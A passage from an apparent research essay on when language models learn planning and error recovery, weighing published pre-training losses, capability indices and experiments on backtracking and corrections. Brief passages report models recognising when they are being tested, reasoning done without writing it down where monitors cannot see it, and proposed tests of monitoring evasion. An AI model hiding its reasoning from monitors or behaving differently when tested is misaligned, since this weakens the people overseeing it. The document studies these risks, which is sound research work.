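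The objection has little force against demonstrations. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a Qwen model's pass@k at every k tested, on real mathematics problems.

Another reply is that training only made rare solutions common. This fits Gemma's six solved problems well, and every successful run of reinforcement learning here probably had some success to build on. But if one success in 20,000 attempts means that a model already has a behaviour, almost no developer could find out which behaviours a model has. An untrained network also gives every response a positive probability, so by the same reasoning pre-training only makes rare text common and can't teach a model anything new, including how to plan.

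The reply is easier to test when the number of attempts is fixed. The evidence from the five-function problems and the merged steps in the grammar holds up under that test, because the trained models solved problems that the starting models missed with the same number of attempts or many more. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for a strategy invented from nothing and did not find one.

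A weaker version of premise 2 could still hold, in which demonstrations in post-training produce narrower or less reliable behaviour than the same demonstrations would earlier. Qu's experiment can't settle this, because its training on the combined examples could equally well be called mid-training or SFT. Qu presents the examples as a model of what mid-training could do, but they were a few hundred examples of supervised training just before reinforcement learning.

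## What the pre-training losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic show

The experiments described so far used small or medium-sized models, and their results may not hold for the largest ones. Developers of the largest models rarely publish anything about their base models, but in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their pre-training losses. These losses are the only public evidence on the question from models of that size.

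The loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor because a token the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so better predictions make a smaller file. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly argues that pre-training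 gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

Pachocki published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, says OpenAI chose this code because the company knows it is not public, so a model can't have memorised it. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

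If post-training only harnesses what prediction has produced, we should be able to infer a lot about a finished model from its base model's loss. Pachocki does not claim that we can infer everything. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki's own list of difficulties with the proposal includes progress made outside pre-training.

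That difficulty is central to the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one number. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b, and each model m gets a single ability score C_m, all chosen so that

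expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

matches the real results as closely as possible. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The table lists Kaplan's figures, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), next to the public scores and intervals from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

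| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Public index (interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 (138–143) |

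The two companies' losses can't be compared because each used its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones, but their scores span 22 points. For scale, the public index puts GPT-3.5 about 10 points below GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public index also puts GPT-4.5 below o3, and their intervals do not overlap, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks does not explain the result.

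### How much the finished models owe to post-training

These figures are evidence against the idea that post-training teaches little more than format. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. From this, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That progress amounted to 26 points on the public index.

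The timing of the gains also fits reinforcement learning as their cause. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, traces this change to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI, whose loss was nearly flat when its scores began to rise faster. Anthropic's loss had fallen well below the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by April 2026, so better pre-training may explain some of its gain.

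Some of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 may not come from post-training either. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, and Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at high settings, so part of the gain came from extra computing on each question. Post-training taught the models to use that extra computing, but GPT-4o did not get the same amount.

Mid-training could also account for part of the difference. If OpenAI had trained o3's base model on extra mathematics before post-training, its loss on OpenAI's code might hardly have changed. Equal losses on one kind of text are therefore weak evidence that two base models can do the same things.

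### Whether loss sets an upper limit

The index can't separate sharpening from expansion, because most benchmarks record how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. In the Omni-MATH experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning nearly tripled a Qwen model's first-attempt success but reduced the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts. An index built from first attempts would record only the improvement. The same could be true of o3, but to find out, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4o's base model hundreds of attempts at the problems o3 solves.

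*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. The figures show that a developer can't infer a finished model's ability from its loss. They are weaker evidence that the base model sets no limit, because a finished model shows only how far one training run took the base model, not how far training could take it. All the models in the table could be below their limits, with o3 closer to its limit than GPT-4o.

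OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length but did not train GPT-4.5 that way, so GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 with the same post-training. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is fairer because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that a better base model helps when the post-training is similar.

The public scores are also weak evidence of a limit. OpenAI's models gained 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, but only 10 points in the twelve months from o1 to GPT-5.2. Since the loss was about the same at the end as at the start, the slowdown could mean that post-training had less left to bring out of the base model. But the first gain includes the one-time introduction of long reasoning, and the scores are imprecise enough that a straight line can pass through the intervals for o1-preview (an early version of o1), o1, o3 and GPT-5.2.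 The later gains may therefore not have slowed at all.

Losses fell and scores rose in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the score on Anthropic's index rose from 149 to 176.4. From Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's strongest internal model, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. We would expect this pattern if better base models had raised the limit, but the companies were also improving their post-training over the same period, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Even among these models, a lower loss did not always come with a higher score. An internal Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

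### Why loss is a poor measure of expressive range

A low average loss can hide poor coverage of particular behaviours, for the reasons given earlier, and the effect is especially strong for recovery. Suppose that one token in a thousand marks the point where a writer gives up on a failed approach, and that training raises the model's probability for that token from 0.1% to 50%. The model would now change course far more often. Yet its average loss would fall by only

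0.001 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 0.006

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is more than four times as large, and it could come entirely from better guesses at variable names. OpenAI's test text is a codebase, and finished code rarely shows the failed attempts behind it. A developer could therefore make a base model much better at recovery with almost no change in the published loss.

Loss can change for reasons unrelated to ability. Kaplan lists several ways to raise it without weakening the model that reinforcement learning produces, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pre-training or adding a second training objective. Two base models with different losses could therefore be equally good starting points for reinforcement learning.

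机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that, as pre-training loss falls, its models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This matters for planning because a model might choose later steps without putting a plan into words.

### METR's reading of the 2026 acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times, and that the capability index did not speed up by as much.

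The relation between loss and capability therefore seems to have changed. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141. Using the earlier ratio of points to loss to predict the later rise would have given a far higher figure.

METR has since offered a possible explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a note of 5 December, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, without reasoning first, while the index often allows long reasoning. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from using longer answers well, and those of 2026 more from better prediction, the index could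 rise steadily even though the loss suddenly fell faster. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Part of the acceleration may also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole effect is an artefact but raises a problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its progress before 2026 was faster than the chart suggests. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is more reliable because all three came after the change.

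Anthropic's curve is a partial check on OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From then to its strongest internal model in November, it fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year. The companies' units differ, but the ratios can be compared, and Anthropic's doubling is much smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold change. So pre-training progress probably sped up at both companies, though OpenAI's figure may be a poor guide to how much.

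### What a limit on loss would do

If a base model's loss tightly limited what post-training could achieve, a cap on loss would also cap capability. Kaplan doubts this. Among the models in the table, for example, a cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that a cap would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe, because intense training on a flawed reward amplifies bad behaviour. In support, Kaplan reports automated tests of four Claude models from the same round of post-training. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Stronger base models also carry a risk, because they may do more of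 their reasoning without writing it down, where people cannot monitor it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agree that a cap on loss would be incomplete. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour the cap because they expect it to slow progress even if post-training continues.

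## Where recovery from errors can be learned

Premise 3 of the argument for earlier training is that planning and recovery are often missing from base models, or too rare to reinforce. Recovery has several parts, and a model may have some of them without the others. An agent that recovers has to:

1. detect that something has gone wrong;
2. locate the cause;
3. undo or revise the faulty step;
4. continue from there to a working result.

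In the date-parser task, the test suite detects the error. Locating the cause is harder, because the test fails in billing, which the agent has not changed. The agent has little to undo except its assumption that billing could wait, and continuing takes only one more edit, to billing.

Ordinary text rarely shows this sequence, because a writer who notices a mistake usually deletes it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Even there, checking a result or abandoning a failed approach was uncommon. This supports premise 3 for mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about software, which neither collection was built to cover.

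### Detecting errors without practice at correcting them

The most controlled test comes from Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which uses word problems generated by a program. Each problem lists relations between quantities, such as the numbers of backpacks in different classrooms, and is solved by computing the quantities one at a time. The arithmetic uses only the integers from 0 to 22, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing which quantity to compute next. The model's most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before it has computed everything that quantity depends on.

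Ye and colleagues trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, using only correct solutions. They then froze it and trained a probe, a small add-on that reads the model's internal state. After the model named the next quantity, the probe predicted whether that quantity could be computed yet. It was right 99% of the time, even though the model had been trained without any errors. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that probes can also reveal some mistakes before the model writes its first step.

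The probe's 99% accuracy is for all the quantities a model might name, but the probe was right only about 60% of the time on the mistakes the model actually made. This makes sense if the model tends to make mistakes when its internal state wrongly marks a quantity as ready.

The researchers then used the probe to undo mistakes. Whenever the probe signalled an error, their program deleted the last sentence and sampled again, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, longer than any in training, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

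When Ye and colleagues replaced the probe with a perfect error detector, detecting errors and retrying at random worked much better. Many of the errors must therefore have been easy to fix once detected, and the weak result with the probe was probably due as much to missed errors as to difficulty in continuing. Ye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting it and retrying at random.

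### Corrections in the pre-training data

To teach correction directly, Ye and colleagues put mistakes into the training solutions:

1. Before each step, the program inserts a false start with probability r. The false start names a quantity that is not ready to compute.
2. A special token meaning "go back" follows it.
3. The program may insert another false start, again with probability r, and so on.
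4. The correct step follows.

This gives an average of about r / (1 − r) false starts per step, or one when r is 0.5. The false starts make solutions longer, so the same number of training tokens covers fewer problems.

The model trained on errors and their corrections still did better. On one version of the 23-operation problems, accuracy was 78.3% with error-free data, 88.3% with r = 0.2 and 94.5% with r = 0.5. A low rate helped less reliably. With r = 0.05, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point on this version but by six points on another. If the same holds for real text, a few corrections may not teach a model much.

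Even after training on so many mistakes, the model made few of them. With r = 0.2, it went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because the correct step was still the most likely one. The correct step can remain the most likely even at r = 0.5. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not. Each ready quantity then comes next with probability 0.25, and each of the others with probability about 0.06, so a model that picks the most likely option will usually choose correctly.

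The false starts help because their corrections show the model what to do after a slip. In error-free data, every quantity is ready to be computed when it is named, so the model learns only to compute it. That continuation is wrong when the model has named a quantity too early.

Real solutions do not come with labelled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried a substitute that is easier to produce. Their program copied the name of a quantity from later in the same solution and marked it as a false start, without checking whether it was wrong. At a rate of 0.2, this raised accuracy on 23-operation problems from 77.7% to 91.0%. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 61.1%, so adding too many of these false starts did harm.

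In all these examples, the go-back token comes immediately after the error, so the model never has to find a mistake it made several steps earlier, as it would in the billing repair. The experiment therefore tests detecting an error, undoing it and continuing, but hardly tests locating it.

### Adding corrections after pre-training

Ye and colleagues next took the model trained on error-free solutions and trained it further on solutions with corrections, using r = 0.2. Most of these runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of a LoRA run sets how large that addition can be. In some runs they also masked the false starts, which means that the model read them but received no training to produce them. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems was:

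| Training | False starts not masked | False starts masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-free pre-training, then LoRA of rank 4 | 59.4% | 73.0% |
| Error-free pre-training, then LoRA of rank 256 | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Error-free pre-training, then training of all weights | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Pre-training with corrections from the start | 88.3% | 90.9% |

The model scored 78.3% before these LoRA runs, so they made it worse. Lack of data doesn't explain this, because the runs used as many tokens on these problems as pre-training did. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the model has to revise its internal computations after a mistake, and that learning to do so takes larger weight changes than LoRA can make. The effect of masking fits this conjecture, since without masking a small LoRA addition may learn to make mistakes more easily than to repair them.

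Training all the weights let the model that learned corrections late catch up with the one that had seen them from the start, though this took twice as many training tokens in total. The paper still strongly advises against using fine-tuning to teach error correction, arguing that such a long run is really continued pre-training.

Allen-Zhu (2025) goes further in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (written up in 2026), stating that training all the weights also fails unless it lasts about as long as pre-training. The 2024 paper describes full training only at the same length as pre-training, so it does not show how much less would have been enough.

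Pre-training on these problems took about 39 billion tokens. If a model needs a fixed amount of practice at correction, mid-training could supply it, since each of Olmo 3's two mid-training runs used 100 billion tokens. If the amount has to match pre-training, as Allen-Zhu suggests, no ordinary mid-training run would be long enough for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

The small model's training data was also unusual because it contained billions of tokens of perfect solutions and no corrections, whereas web text contains at least a few. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LoRA can fail to teach a skill that is completely absent, but weaker evidence about whether it can strengthen a rare one.

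Allen-Zhu's own experiments concern a different skill. Some use transformers with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens at a cost of roughly $100,000. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says only that each of three more people was born in the same year as someone in the first group. It asks for the birth year of one person in the second group. Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter models were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

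From this, Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples into pre-training early, and simple two-step examples well before training reaches a trillion tokens. But no run varied when such examples appeared or tested whether post-training could add the skill. The test also required an answer with no written reasoning. The models could give a directly stated birth year almost perfectly, so writing down the intermediate person might have solved the problem. An agent recovering from an error can usually write out its diagnosis, so the two-step result is weak evidence about when it should learn to recover.

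### Teaching a model to go back before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues found that much less late training was enough. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

To explain the difference, they had another language model count four behaviours in the answers:

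- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that has failed;
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps;
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target back to the given numbers.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed limited backtracking. Premise 3 therefore fits Llama better than Qwen, at least on this puzzle. Qwen's developers had included synthetic mathematics in its pre-training data, which may explain its backtracking.

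The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to show chosen combinations of the four behaviours. Every combination included backtracking, and each one helped. After priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not explain the gain.

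Examples whose final answers were all wrong worked as well as correct ones. An example with a wrong final answer can still contain useful checks, such as noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high, so this result does not mean that any text with words such as "wait" would work. The examples probably taught the model how to continue a search, and the reward then taught it which searches succeed. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer.

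This is better evidence about recovery than a count of phrases, because the share of solved puzzles also rose. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen self-correction once a model does it often enough. But it also supports premise 1, since the unprimed Llama model did not develop self-correction by itself in 250 steps.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether more general text could replace the puzzle examples. They selected mathematical web documents that contained the four behaviours, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued pre-training Llama on the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A control set, rewritten in the same way from documents with few of these behaviours, brought little improvement.

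They present this as evidence for changing the pre-training data. But each set contained only 8.3 million tokens, about one twelve-thousandth of a single Olmo 3 mid-training run, and Llama was trained on them after its pre-training had finished. Priming, which is ordinary SFT, also worked after pre-training. These results are evidence against premise 2, because a little post-training made up for what Llama lacked.

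Llama learned to backtrack with far less training than Ye and colleagues' model, and there are several possible reasons. Llama was a larger model with broad pre-training, which probably included text in which people change their minds. Recovery is also easy in Countdown, because a failed combination of numbers does no lasting damage and the model can try another. A coding agent, by contrast, may have to continue from a half-finished change to ten files.

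### Training on the end of a failed attempt

A developer can also make recovery examples from a model's own failures. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, did this with two Qwen models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1:

1. The model attempts each of about 3,000 mathematics problems eight times, and a program keeps the failures.
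2. The program cuts each failed attempt in half and discards the second half.
3. The model writes five new endings for the first half.
4. The program keeps the endings that reach the correct answer.
5. The model trains on these endings, with the loss masked on the first half.

If x is the problem, u the first half of the failed attempt and v₁ … v_m the tokens of the new ending, the loss is

L = − Σ_j log p_θ(v_j | x, u, v₁, …, v_{j−1})

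The sum has no terms for the tokens of the faulty beginning u, so training makes the correct ending more likely after u without making u itself more likely.

The comparison was rejection fine-tuning on the same number of fully correct attempts. Accuracy on two tests was:

| Model and test | Before | Correct attempts | Recovered attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
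| 7 billion parameters, Minerva | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14 billion parameters, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Training on recovered attempts gave better results in every row, but training on ordinary correct attempts produced at least half of each gain. Practice at recovery can account for at most the remaining one to three points.

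Even those points are hard to interpret, because nobody checked where the errors were, and the first half of a failed attempt may contain no mistake. The selection also produces the fewest examples of the hardest recoveries. A beginning from which the model succeeds 50% of the time yields, on average, ten times as many usable endings as one from which it succeeds 5% of the time.

Chen, Gao and colleagues cite the model's wording as evidence of self-correction. After training on recovered attempts, the model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 for the other method, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. But a model can write these phrases without correcting its mistake, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, forcing a base model to write "Wait" lowered its accuracy. A direct test would start both models from the same faulty partial solutions and count how often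 each reached the right answer.

They also report that more data kept helping their method, while rejection fine-tuning got worse beyond a certain amount. On AIME 2025, more data helped only when it included a second round of recovery examples, made from attempts that had failed again in the first round. With first-round examples only, accuracy fell from 40.0% with 8,000 examples to 33.3% with 10,000. Adding second-round examples raised the 33.3% to 43.3%. If this result is reliable, practice on harder recoveries matters more than extra practice on easy ones.

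Post-training clearly improved these models, but they could already recover sometimes, since they wrote all the successful endings themselves. The method could not start with a model that never recovers. Such a model would first need demonstrations, which these models had received in post-training.

### Recovery in coding agents

Neither number puzzles nor mathematics problems give the model unexpected output from a tool. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, tried to prepare models for such output using ordinary code. Their idea rests on an analogy. A program calls a function, gets back a value computed elsewhere and carries on with it, much as an agent runs a command and has to use the result. They built the training data from 968 Python repositories:

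1. A program maps which functions in a file call each other or belong to the same class.
2. It scores each function for complexity, H, and for how well the rest of the file reveals what the function does, I.
3. It combines the scores as H × I / (H + I), lowers the result for functions that would be too hard to infer, and removes functions that score above a threshold from the file.
4. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, sees the file with the gap and writes its reasoning and a replacement function.
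5. A second copy of Gemini compares the replacement with the original, and the program keeps the best examples.
6. The model in training reads the code before and after the gap and learns to produce the reasoning and the replacement.

The combined score is high only when both H and I are high. For example, H = 0.40 and I = 0.48 give a score of 0.22, well above the threshold of 0.08. The full set has 400,000 examples and 2.6 billion tokens. A fifth of the examples remove two or three related functions at once.

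After this mid-training, Wang and colleagues put the models through existing post-training for coding agents. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, compared with 26.2% after the same post-training alone. Among attempts in which a tool had returned an error message, the share that still ended in a working repair rose from 24.8% to 28.8%.

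About nine in ten attempts contained an error message, with or without the mid-training, so this recovery rate is close to the overall success rate. Almost anything that helped the agent solve more tasks would have raised it. Some of the errors were also minor, such as a failed text replacement, which an agent can often fix by repeating the edit more carefully.

The agent revised its work more, making 7.4 edits per solved task, up from 3.3. Most of the additional solved tasks came from a sharp drop in attempts that ended with no repair, while failures to find the right place in the code fell only slightly. The agent therefore seems to have improved more at continuing to work on a problem than at finding the code to change. However, success on the 88 tasks that required changes to several functions in one file rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, which suggests that the model also became better at following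 how functions depend on each other.

The training data contained no failed attempts or corrections, so better general knowledge of code may have improved recovery as a side effect. Learning from Gemini accounts for only part of the gain, since in tests on a smaller model, examples without Gemini's reasoning produced about half as much improvement as examples with it.

Wang and colleagues use "mid-training" in an unusual sense, because they started from models already trained to follow instructions. The new data therefore helped even after some post-training. The researchers did not try the same examples during pre-training or mix them into the final stage, so their result is better evidence that the data helps than that it should be used at a particular time.

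### Which parts need early training

These experiments suggest that some parts of recovery need more training than others, but none shows that a model must learn any part during pre-training.

Undoing a step seems to take the least training to learn. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught Llama to abandon failed approaches, even when the examples had wrong answers. If the base model has seen a broad range of text, a developer has no strong reason to change pre-training to teach this skill.

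An agent often needs no special training to detect its mistakes, because a failed test or an error message reveals them. Mistakes that no tool reports are harder to detect. The probe missed many of these when the model's own computation was wrong, so the remedy may be a model that understands the task better, which depends on general ability and therefore partly on pre-training.

The case for earlier training is strongest for recovering from mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a model that had not been trained on corrections needed a long run on new data, with all its weights updated, to learn to make them. That is closer to mid-training than to a short SFT stage. If a model already recovers sometimes, post-training on its own successful recoveries can make them more frequent, although the measured benefit over training on ordinary correct solutions is small.

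There is almost no evidence about when to train a model to locate the cause of an error. Ye and colleagues placed every mistake next to its correction, and the puzzle and mathematics experiments did not measure this skill separately. The billing repair depends on this skill most. Finding the cause there requires knowing how the parser, the billing module and the stored invoices are connected, and a few demonstrations of repairs are unlikely to teach that if the base model doesn't already know it.

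## Where planning can be learned

Premise 3 claims that base models often lack planning as well as recovery. This is harder to test for planning. A failed test shows where an agent ought to recover, but nothing in a transcript marks the moment when a model chose a later step. The plan can also be in different places, each of which needs its own test:

| Where the plan is | Example in the date-parser task | How to detect it |
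| --- | --- | --- |
| Written text | The agent writes that billing may need the conversion later, so it belongs in a shared function | Delete or change the written plan and see whether the edit changes |
| The network's activations | While the agent writes the function's first line, the network already represents a token that comes several words later | Suppress that representation and see whether the words in between change too |
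| Rounds of action | The agent looks for code that calls the parser because its later edits depend on the result | Limit the number of rounds and see which tasks the agent can no longer solve |

Evidence about one kind of plan is weak evidence about the others. A network that looks eight tokens ahead may still be unable to organise a change to ten files.

### Plans inside the network

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for internal plans in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in both its base and instruction-tuned versions. They used sparse autoencoders to break the network's activity into features, as Du and colleagues did. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later token if it passes two tests:

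1. It promotes that token. Passing the feature through the network's output layer shows which tokens it makes more likely, and the later token must be near the top of the list.
2. Suppressing it early changes the whole path to that token. The next token must change, at least one token in between must change, and the later token must disappear from the output.

In one task, the model had to write a program that sorted a list of pairs by the second value in each pair. As it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the digit 1, which came eight tokens later and specified which value to sort by. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

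The researchers examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation, where a token's feature matters only just before the token appears, in 11. Results for the other 36 were unclear. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks (54%).

The instruction-tuned model had solved all 24 tasks, so we would expect any other model to do worse on them. That doesn't explain why all six of the base model's failures were on planning tasks. If the failures had fallen at random, all six would have been on planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. But the planning tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

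When the researchers ran the same tests on the base model, it often planned too, sometimes badly. One task asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The base model planned toward both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from an incorrect one. Suppressing the features for the minus sign made it write the correct formula. In another task, the instruction-tuned model planned to sort a list of digits, while the base model planned to use Python's "max" function and never sorted them.

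Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The tetrahedral case supports this, because the base model already had the right plan alongside a competing one. The sorting case fits less well, because they found no sign of the right plan in the base model. Both are single examples from a 2-billion-parameter model. Size or training data may matter a lot, since Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before starting a line of verse, while Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with no detectable plan.

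These results are evidence against the strict form of premise 3, since at least one base model plans before any post-training. But the plans span only a few tokens of code, and deciding that two modules should share a function takes far more planning.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Written solutions make it possible to separate choosing a method from carrying it out. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, did this for three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1-mini reduce the correct solution of each MATH-500 problem to its essential steps, usually three or four, without the calculations. It then graded 64 attempts per problem:

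- The plan grade is the share of attempts that contain every essential step.
- The execution grade is the share of those attempts that also carry out the steps correctly.

Even the smallest model included the right steps for most problems. Execution improved much more than planning as model size increased, and GRPO also improved execution more. GRPO removed many elementary mistakes in arithmetic and logic but few mistakes about high-school mathematics. Before training, just writing "block" instead of "unit" could change the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of reaching the right answer.

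The grader checked whether the steps appeared anywhere in the solution, so a model that worked out each step only when it got there would still get full marks for planning. The plan grade therefore measures whether the model knows the method, but it is weak evidence of whether the model chose that method in advance.

GRPO did not help with the hardest problems. Qin and colleagues sampled each model 64 times per problem at several temperatures and counted the problems solved at the best temperature. GRPO hardly changed this count for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training, the model could solve two new problems in a sample of the training set and none in the test set. They call this limit a "coverage wall" and attribute it to weak planning.

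The grades don't establish that explanation. They are averages over all the problems, and on average planning was the easier part. The unsolved problems may have needed methods the model hadn't learned or long calculations it always got wrong. Grading plans on the unsolved problems alone would be a better test.

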